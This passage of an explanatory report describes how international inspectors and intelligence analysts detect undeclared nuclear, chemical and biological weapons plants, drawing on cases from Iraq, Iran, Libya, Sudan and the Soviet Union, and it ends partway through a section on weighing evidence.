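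The plant's size was part of the case against it. With room for about 3,000 centrifuges, each producing an assumed 1 SWU a year, the plant would need more than 30 years to produce the roughly 100,000 SWU needed for one year's fuel for a large power reactor. But it could make about two and a half significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year if it started from uranium already enriched to 5 percent. Iran said that it wanted a protected backup in case Natanz was attacked. That could explain why the plant was small and built inside a mountain, but not why Iran had kept it secret from the IAEA.

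IAEA inspectors visited in October and confirmed that Iran was building an enrichment plant. Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges, so swipe samples could not have revealed enrichment there.

### Defectors, whistleblowers and stolen documents

The most convincing witnesses provide evidence that others can test. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona complex, gave the *Sunday Times* about 60 photographs of the site in 1986, and the newspaper had nuclear scientists question him before it published his account. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then handed inspectors a large collection of documents and blamed him for hiding them. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. His claim turned out to be largely true, but it had little influence on the decision to go to war in 2003.

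An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball had much more influence. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons plants, and the American case for war relied heavily on his account. The CIA did not question him in person until after the invasion. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up, saying he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. Repetition can make a source like this look stronger than it is, because three reports from the same informant are easily mistaken for three separate pieces of evidence.

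Documents can be fabricated too. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave the IAEA letters that supposedly showed Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon found that they were forged. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

In 2018, Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and a similar number of computer files from Iran's nuclear archive in a Tehran warehouse. Iran called the material fabricated, but it reportedly helped direct the IAEA to places such as Varamin and Marivan. Uranium particles found at those sites support the documents about them, though they can't prove that every page is authentic. Most of the archive concerned work before 2004, so even a genuine document from it would be little evidence of what Iran was doing in 2018.

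Analysts can also be too sceptical. In the 1970s a human source told American intelligence that China had made weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. Kemp recounts that analysts could not check the report and kept saying there was no credible evidence of a Chinese centrifuge plant. The existence of China's programme remained in doubt for almost two decades.

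## Inspecting sites and drawing safeguards conclusions

A tip, a trade record or a satellite image can make the IAEA suspicious, but the agency has to test that suspicion before it can accuse a state. It does this mainly by comparing what the state has declared with what inspectors find. The aims of the standard safeguards agreement are to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time and to deter it "by the risk of early detection".

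### Checking a declaration

NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Each state tells the IAEA what material it holds and sends design information for each facility. Inspectors then carry out design verification, checking that the plant matches its drawings. An extra pipe or an unexplained room could let material leave without passing a measuring point. Inspectors can spot these features more easily before concrete and machinery cover them.

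Under the original version of Code 3.1, a state normally had to send the IAEA design information for a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran relied on the original version in 2009 to defend its late declaration of Fordow, and in February 2021 it again stopped applying the modified version. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, Iran is the only state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

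Once a plant is running, the operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material and inspectors check them. Over a given period, they calculate:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and the count should match the station's records exactly. At a plant that handles nuclear material as liquids, powders or gases, the measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error.

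Suppose a large reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts the expected uncertainty of such a plant's plutonium balance at about 1 percent, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they raise the alarm when more than about 132 kg (1.65 × 80) seems to be missing. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time. A loss would have to reach about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of being detected.

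Inspectors at a plant this size therefore can't rely on an annual balance. They calculate the balance more often and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between measurements. The National Academies' confidence that safeguards would detect any significant diversion from a declared site depends on these measures as well as the accounts.

An intact seal also saves work, because the inspector can rely on the last measurement of a container instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025.

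How often inspectors need to return depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA has a one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a three-month goal for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel, and a one-year goal for low-enriched uranium.

### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

Many discrepancies turn out to be clerical errors or poor measurements, so the agency first asks the state to explain. It may also ask for records, interview staff or take swipe samples. If the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, the agency's next steps depend on which agreements the state has accepted.

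Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors on routine visits can go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA can request a special inspection if it considers the information it has insufficient to do its job, but it has rarely done so. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to investigate work done under the previous regime. In 1993 the agency requested one at two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused. The agency never formally requested one in Syria, although Syria refused for years to let it visit places possibly connected with the Al-Kibar reactor. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the agency cannot enter a site if the state refuses.

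Governments wrote the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and the IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors gain "complementary access", which lets them visit places outside the routine inspection points, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

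Away from nuclear sites and other declared locations, the agency normally needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve before it can request complementary access. The state can also take steps to protect commercial secrets. But these requests are an ordinary part of the protocol, so they cause much less confrontation than a special inspection.

If the inspectors and the state cannot settle a serious question, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member governments. The board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. The IAEA's statute directs the board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but the timing is political. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not refer the case to the council until February 2006. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto action.

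### What the IAEA concludes each year

The agency publishes its conclusions annually. Where it can't draw the broader conclusion, it may still draw a narrower one, that a state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA's results for 2024 covered 190 states:

| State's position | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
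| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small holdings | 15 | None |
| Agreement covering only specified items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |
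| Voluntary agreement with a recognised nuclear power | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

One of the 15 states with the outdated exemption also had an Additional Protocol, which brings the number with both agreements to 137.

According to the EU, the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because inspectors could not verify some previously declared material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control. The inspectors found no sign of a proliferation concern there.

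Even the broader conclusion doesn't prove that a state has no hidden plant, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely the agency is to notice a small one. The narrower conclusion is firmer because inspectors can measure the material.

### Monitoring large centrifuge plants

Even at a declared plant, inspectors might not measure the material soon enough. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) considers a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large power reactors. This plant can do the roughly 5,000 SWU of work needed for one significant quantity in 11 hours. Converting the plant to make weapon-grade uranium would add time, but the first significant quantity might still take only days, so a monthly visit could be too late.

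They therefore looked at instruments that could watch the plant between visits. The plant has eight units, each with separate pipes for feed, product and tails, and an online enrichment monitor would sit on each of the 24 pipes. A gamma-ray detector in the monitor measures the density of uranium-235 in the gas, while temperature and pressure sensors are used to determine the density of the gas as a whole. Together, these measurements give the enrichment. The IAEA introduced this type of monitor in Iran in January 2016 to check compliance with the nuclear deal.

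The enrichment monitors don't measure how much uranium passes through. Scales under the plant's feed and output cylinders can provide this measurement, so inspectors could keep a nearly continuous uranium balance for each unit. The operator would share control of the scales, however, so Goldston and colleagues recommended developing flow meters that the IAEA could keep under its own seals. Separate stations would weigh cylinders before they left the plant and count the neutrons they emit. Uranium-234 gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of the fluorine in uranium hexafluoride. Since centrifuges enrich uranium-234 along with uranium-235, the neutron count also helps inspectors estimate how much uranium-235 a cylinder holds.

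Operators worry about revealing commercial secrets, so each instrument might send only two bits of information every six hours. One would indicate whether the instrument was working, and the other whether everything looked normal or a person needed to check. This protects the plant's data but makes false alarms a serious problem. The 24 enrichment monitors would send about 35,000 reports a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, inspectors would get about 35 a year from these instruments alone. Keeping the average to one a year or fewer would require a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 35,000 reports.

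Routine maintenance can also produce unusual readings, so Goldston and colleagues wanted several independent types of evidence before inspectors acted. One option is a laser that detects hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride meets moist air. Another is a camera whose software reports changes in the pipework without transmitting the picture. They also suggested robots that would carry neutron detectors around the plant, though they considered this more speculative.

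If the signals agreed, inspectors could demand entry to the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice, under existing procedures for enrichment plants. If the operator turned them away, or they found serious misuse, the director general could convene the board within hours. The response could then be as fast as the threat, provided the instruments were installed and the state kept them running. In 2016 only the enrichment monitors were ready for use. The cylinder stations and the data-sharing system for the scales were still in development.

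### Antineutrinos from fusion plants

Researchers are also designing safeguards for fusion power plants, which nobody yet operates commercially. These plants don't need uranium or plutonium, but they produce intense bursts of neutrons that could turn uranium placed inside them into plutonium. Some of that uranium would also split, and the fragments would emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any amount of shielding.

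Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, simulated a one-tonne detector 25 metres from a fusion plant with 1,500 megawatts of fusion power. The detector is made of a plastic that flashes when radiation deposits energy in it. An antineutrino occasionally strikes a hydrogen nucleus in the plastic and produces a positron and a neutron. Their signals occur close together in time and space, which helps distinguish them from background radiation. The reaction needs an antineutrino energy of at least 1.8 million electronvolts, and most of the radioactive metal in the plant emits nothing the detector would register.

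In the test case, the operator made 8 to 10 kg of plutonium in a month, depending on the plant's design. At 60 megawatts, the lower of the two simulated fission powers, the detector would record about 20 antineutrinos a day. The study assumed that cosmic rays would cause about 20 background events a day. Over 30 days, plutonium production would therefore add about 600 events to a cosmic background of about 600, which would vary by chance by only about 25. The plant's own radioactivity would add some background, but the excess would still be obvious.

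Slower production is harder to detect. The table shows how much plutonium an operator could make before the detector's chance of picking it up reached 95 percent, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The two designs use different liquids around the fusion fuel.

| Observation time | Lead-lithium design | Molten-salt design |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.9 kg | 2.4 kg |
| 180 days | 2.6 kg | 6.9 kg |
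| 360 days | 3.7 kg | 9.9 kg |
| 1,800 days | 8.5 kg | 22.5 kg |

Longer observation reveals slower production, but the total that could go unnoticed still grows. That total reaches 8 kg, one significant quantity, after 237 days for the molten-salt design and 1,609 days for the lead-lithium design. Inspectors would need other checks, which should be fairly simple because a fusion plant has no ordinary reason to contain uranium.

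The results come from a simulation, and nobody has measured the antineutrinos from uranium split by fusion neutrons of this energy. The design also assumes the equivalent of 6 to 7 metres of concrete between the fusion fuel and the detector, though the plant's own structure might provide most of it.

Antineutrino detection would not help much in a search for hidden reactors, because the number of antineutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance. A detector 2.5 km from a reactor would have to weigh 10,000 tonnes to record as many events as a one-tonne detector at 25 m.

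### Iran since June 2025

All these methods depend on access, and the IAEA had lost much of its access in Iran before the war. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. That month, inspectors also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, so the agency can't say how many Iran now has.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate on undeclared nuclear material and activities, including the uranium particles from sites such as Turquzabad. Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that this was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades. The board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. This second finding concerned what inspectors could check and did not establish that Iran had diverted any material.

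Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, put Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 9,875 kg. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, 184 kg up to 20 percent and about 6,000 kg up to 5 percent. By Goldston and colleagues' idealised figures, the 6,000 kg alone could be feedstock for up to ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent material and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. Those 8 kg contain about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the uncertainty in June 2025 was small, but it has since grown to cover the whole stockpile.

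Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to undamaged facilities and by late February 2026 had visited all but one at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran kept them out of the bombed facilities. On 20 November 2025, the board called for regular reports on the verification of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and on the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

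In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnel complex, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to inspect the relevant tunnels and count the material. Iran refused. It had already told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks.

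The vehicles might have been removing uranium, delivering equipment or bringing earth to protect the entrance. Satellite images can show activity at the tunnels but can't account for the material inside. The uranium enriched to 60 percent would weigh only about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride, so a single truck could carry it. To establish how much is still there, inspectors would have to find the containers, weigh them and measure their contents.

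The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped once more. Satellite images were good enough to assess damage to buildings. In March the agency saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June but learned nothing there about the missing stockpile.

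That month, an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran seemed to open the way for inspectors to return. Grossi said that the accord gave them access, but two days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to allow it (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Iran's position has prevailed so far. In November, Grossi told the board that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites. By then the agency had gone 17 months without verifying highly enriched uranium that it aims to check monthly.

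The agency also hasn't seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the war. In February it offered to review the design information in Tehran if it could not do so at the site. Iran said only that the plant had been attacked. By November, the plant's exact location was still unknown, and the agency had become "increasingly concerned" about Iran's refusal to let it inspect the plant or see the design, Reuters reports.

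Grossi said in June that if inspectors return, their first task will be to check whether their seals are intact and whether any material is missing. Intact seals would let them rely on many of their earlier measurements. If the bombing broke containers open, they would have to estimate how much uranium had escaped into the rubble. About 42 kg of 60 percent uranium contains one significant quantity, so a 10 percent error in accounting for the 440.9 kg could conceal enough for a bomb.

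## Looking for chemical and biological weapons plants

People looking for chemical or biological weapons plants have much less evidence to work with than people looking for enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but they would recognise it if they found it. Uranium enriched to 60 percent does not occur in nature, its dust lasts for decades, and inspectors have a record of how much there should be.

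A nerve agent contains ordinary elements, such as carbon and phosphorus, in their usual isotopic proportions. Only the molecule is distinctive, and it may break down within days. A biological agent has a distinctive genetic sequence, but anthrax bacteria live in the soil of many countries, and vaccine makers have good reasons to keep dangerous organisms. Plants that make pesticides, drugs and vaccines also use much the same equipment as weapons plants.

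Material accounting is little help in detecting biological weapons production. Inspectors can compare the plutonium entering a plant with the plutonium leaving it, but a few living cells can multiply into a large batch, so the amount a laboratory started with reveals little about what it has now.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most specific trace | Isotope ratios not found in nature | The agent or its breakdown products | The organism's genetic sequence |
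| How long it lasts | Decades | Days to years | Days to decades |
| Civilian users of similar equipment | Few | Pesticide and drug makers | Vaccine, drug and food makers |
| Amount that matters militarily | Kilograms | Usually tonnes | Kilograms or less |
| International inspectorate | IAEA | OPCW | None |

### Rabta

Chemical agents are dangerous to the people who make them, so a weapons plant may have unusually strong ventilation, corrosion-resistant equipment and elaborate waste treatment. Analysts also look for heavy security and purchases of precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents. But a pesticide factory might have most of these features. "A chemical manufacturing plant is a chemical manufacturing plant," William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told reporters when discussing Libya's plant at Rabta. The Los Angeles Times article *Verification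 of Gas Plant a Murky Task* adds that US officials thought human sources were far better suited to identifying a weapons plant than satellite photographs.

The Los Angeles Times' *Dead Dogs, Surveillance* (1989) describes how American analysts correctly identified Rabta as a chemical weapons plant. In 1985 satellites photographed a large construction project in the desert, about 70 miles from Tripoli, with no roads or power supply nearby. Libya called it a pharmaceutical plant. Intelligence reports then linked a main supplier, the Iraqi businessman Ihsan Barbouti, to a chemical weapons plant in Iraq. Later images showed oversized ventilation equipment, and informants among the foreign workers described the layout inside. Japan had also shipped metalworking machinery that could make shell casings but that a drug factory did not seem to need.

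The best evidence came from an accident in August 1988, when toxic waste leaked during a trial run and killed a pack of wild dogs. Libyan officials called a West German firm over open international lines for emergency advice, and a Western intelligence service intercepted the calls. Within weeks, satellites photographed anti-aircraft missiles around the site.

Ventilation alone would have been weak evidence, because ordinary factories use similar systems to control pollution. The case was strong because the evidence from the machinery, the informants and the calls was largely independent, and a drug factory was a poor explanation for all of it together. Libya was also easy to watch because it had little industry and depended on foreign workers. A similar plant in an industrial region would have attracted less attention.

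Rabta's output was less certain than its purpose. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* reports that the plant could supposedly make 10,000 pounds of agent a day, but that American and German intelligence sources put its total production of mustard gas at about 30 tons by March 1990. The plant would have made that much in about a week at the supposed rate. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 and later declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, reasonably close to the intelligence estimate. It then obtained permission to convert Rabta to making medicines, which it had originally claimed was the plant's purpose.

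### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The strike followed al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa. According to CBS News' *Sudan Plant*, US officials said that a soil sample secretly taken near the factory contained EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX.

The chemistry of the sample is in doubt. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that the Americans supposedly analysed it a month after collecting it. Laboratories working for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, added EMPTA to Sudanese soil to see how long it lasted. Much of it broke down within a day, and after five days they could recover less than 2 percent. If it kept disappearing at that rate, the share left after 30 days would be:

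0.02⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or less than one part in ten billion

Any EMPTA in the sample may have lasted longer if the sample was promptly frozen or dried. The United States did not publish how it was stored, so outsiders cannot tell whether a month-old sample could plausibly have contained detectable EMPTA.

EMPTA breaks down into a compound called EMPA, which probably lasts for years. British scientists found a similar breakdown product of the nerve agent sarin in a Kurdish village four years after an attack. At Al-Shifa, investigators took samples from 13 places, including an intact septic tank that had collected chemicals from the whole factory. WSWS (1999), a socialist news site, reports that none contained EMPTA or EMPA. Idris paid for the study, so the results call for caution, but they make regular production of EMPTA in the factory unlikely. They are weaker evidence against the presence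 of a few sealed containers of EMPTA.

American officials also said EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but the OPCW contradicted them, according to a New York Times report cited by WSWS (1998). This objection is less damaging to the American case because, even if EMPTA has some commercial use, a factory making antibiotics and painkillers had no obvious need for it.

The chain of custody, the record of who held a sample from collection to analysis, was a more serious problem. A CIA operative had collected the soil outside the factory, and the United States released neither the laboratory data nor material for others to test, so outsiders could not check for contamination or a mistaken identification. Even a correct result would not have shown that the EMPTA came from inside the factory. The public evidence does not establish that Al-Shifa made a nerve-agent precursor, although it cannot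 prove that the original sample contained no EMPTA.

### How the OPCW checks the chemical industry

OPCW inspectors follow rules designed to prevent this kind of dispute, sealing samples and documenting every transfer. They can analyse the samples on site in a portable laboratory or send them to outside laboratories that have passed the organisation's proficiency tests. The usual instrument separates the compounds in a sample and breaks them into charged fragments. Analysts then compare the pattern of fragment masses with a library of known chemicals.

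Good laboratory work cannot make up for uncertainty about where a sample came from. In 2024 Ukraine gave the OPCW samples from a reported chemical incident, and two laboratories identified the riot control agent CS in them, but investigators needed other evidence to establish who had released it.

Most OPCW inspections start from declarations. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their work with chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with progressively larger civilian uses. Members must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, because owners might be able to adapt some of them. OPCW (2025) gives the number of industry inspections in 2024 and the working days they took:

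| Type of plant | Inspections | Average inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 8 |

More than 4,000 plants in the last group are open to inspection. At 137 visits a year, inspectors would need about 30 years to inspect each one once. The visits may deter owners from misusing declared plants, but they are a poor way to find undeclared ones.

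Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of running an undeclared plant can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters vote. The accused state cannot refuse outright, but it can propose a different boundary for the search, according to the treaty text published by FAS. It can also cover equipment unrelated to the accusation and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country, though inspectors may monitor traffic leaving the site in the meantime.

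No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there is no public sign of a request since. One reason may be the considerable risk to the accuser. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim vindication, and the request may reveal what the accuser's intelligence services know. Governments have preferred sanctions, force or less formal investigations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected Syrian chemical weapons sites.

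Practical problems might also delay a challenge inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named the airport or other entry point that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for the team. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, but nobody knows how well one would work against a government determined to obstruct it.

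### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but the Syrian government continued to use chemical weapons. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration and never confirmed that it was complete, but they did not know where to find what was missing.

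That changed after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria's UN ambassador said the new authorities had helped inspectors make 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). OPCW (2026) reports that a sample taken at an undeclared location in August 2025 contained both a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The inspectors had had suitable laboratories all along, so the new government's cooperation probably made the difference.

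Funding shortages may now limit this work. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. In November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

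### The Soviet biological programme

A biological weapons plant may also have special ventilation, strict containment and heavy security. Other possible indicators include animal testing, large purchases of growth medium (the nutrients in which microbes grow) and scientists who suddenly stop publishing. Vaccine production and defensive research can explain all of these signs. The amounts of agent can also be much smaller than at a chemical weapons plant.

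The scale of even a very large biological weapons programme can remain hidden. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while expanding its biological weapons work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western intelligence services suspected violations but did not understand the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

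The best physical evidence came from an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders could not investigate on site until 1992, when the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues began interviewing families and mapping where the victims had been.

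Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from a military compound. Animals had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Infections from tainted meat would not normally line up with the wind. Autopsy samples that Russian pathologists had hidden from the authorities also showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. These findings make an airborne release from the compound by far the best explanation.

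Meselson's team estimated that the escaped material might have weighed less than a gram. Such a small release left clear evidence only because it killed people, and outsiders could not trace it until 13 years later, after a change of government. Ordinary operation of the same plant might have left no comparable evidence outside the fence.

### Growth medium and mobile laboratories in Iraq

Inspectors had more success with purchase records in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Iraq could not account for much of the material, and in July 1995 it admitted having produced biological agents. The quantity purchased made Iraq's claim of civilian use untenable, though the purchases alone did not identify the plants.

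The later claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories shows how analysts can explain away contrary evidence. It came mainly from Curveball, the Iraqi engineer who later admitted inventing his story. He said vehicles entered and left a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall across the route he described. Some analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, nevertheless presented drawings of the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

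That spring, American and Kurdish forces found two trailers that resembled Curveball's description. In a public report, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called them the strongest evidence yet of a hidden biological weapons programme. Iraqis said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which the agencies dismissed as a probable cover story. Technical experts sent to examine the trailers had already concluded they were unsuitable for making biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

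The trailers resembled what Curveball had described, which persuaded analysts who already believed him. But the trailers lacked several features needed for biological work, and if the analysts had started from the equipment alone, this should have counted heavily against the weapons explanation.

### Project Bacchus

In the late 1990s, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small biological production plant from commercial equipment in a project called Bacchus. According to a later account quoted in emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), the aim was to determine whether such a plant would produce an observable intelligence signature.

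The team used a small abandoned building in a closed part of the Nevada Test Site, according to the defence website GlobalSecurity.org (*Nevada Test Site*). They produced a harmless substitute with properties similar to anthrax. Agency officials told AlterNet that they then tested whether the plant gave off signatures detectable from outside (*A Visit to a Government Germ Factory*, 2001).

The plant worked, and the purchases reportedly raised no alarm. This suggests that buying ordinary equipment may not expose a small biological programme. It is much weaker evidence that such a plant would escape every form of detection, partly because the agency has not published a full account of what its sensors recorded.

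The closed site also made discovery less likely, because it kept away neighbours and local officials who might have noticed something. The builders were working for the government, so they had little reason to fear an informant. Because the product was harmless, they did not have to obtain a dangerous organism, protect themselves from it or risk an outbreak like Sverdlovsk. The test also did not cover using the product as a weapon.

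Bacchus was also only one trial. Even if every purchase check and sensor had missed the plant, one miss would be statistically compatible with a detection probability as high as 95 percent, since a method that good still fails about once in twenty attempts. Estimating the detection probability would require repeated trials with searchers who did not know where the plant was, and estimating the false-alarm rate would require tests on harmless laboratories.

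### Attempts to verify the biological treaty

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not reliably catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes verification talks as largely stagnant since then and the convention as essentially a "gentleman's agreement".

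Members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, which are less contentious than inspections. In a message to the group's meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty still had neither body and provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

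The United States appeared to change course in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...", Responsible Statecraft reports. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, noted the apparent break with two decades of American opposition but found little substance in the proposal. Fourteen months later, there is no public sign of a working system, or of an agreement on what data it would use and who would run it.

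Software could plausibly help compare declarations, purchases and scientific publications. But it would probably also flag many harmless sites, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to visit them. Better software would flag fewer harmless sites, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a building. The software would also have to look beyond human disease, since Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

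### Whether biological verification is worth attempting

Critics of verification argue that the treaty mainly forbids a purpose, which inspectors cannot detect by taking samples. Defensive and offensive researchers may study the same organism with the same equipment. A cheating state would leave its secret plant off the declaration, and small chemical reactors and automated laboratories could make both chemical and biological sites harder to recognise. Inspections might create false confidence, because a clean result is weak evidence of compliance if most violators would pass.

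Supporters reply that verification can make cheating harder even if it doesn't catch every cheat. A cheating state would have to keep its declarations, purchase records and employees' accounts consistent for years, and inspectors would need to find only one serious contradiction. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue for declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, though they think early progress is unlikely.

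Checks are more useful against programmes that last longer and need more people and sites. If checks had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a programme each year, they would have a 65 percent chance of exposing it within ten years. The Soviet programme ran for longer than that and had many sites to explain. A plant like Bacchus, operating briefly with a small staff, would give inspectors far fewer opportunities to detect it.

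## Weighing the evidence together

Analysts usually have to combine several weak signs to judge whether a hidden plant exists. The arithmetic is simple, but people usually overestimate how strongly a positive result suggests a plant. A negative result is also weak evidence unless the search was likely to find a plant if one existed.

### Why most flagged buildings are harmless

Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a centrifuge plant, and one of them does. A detection method flags a real plant 90 percent of the time and a harmless building 1 percent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 real plants and about 100 harmless buildings, so the chance that any one flagged building is the plant is:

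0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 percent

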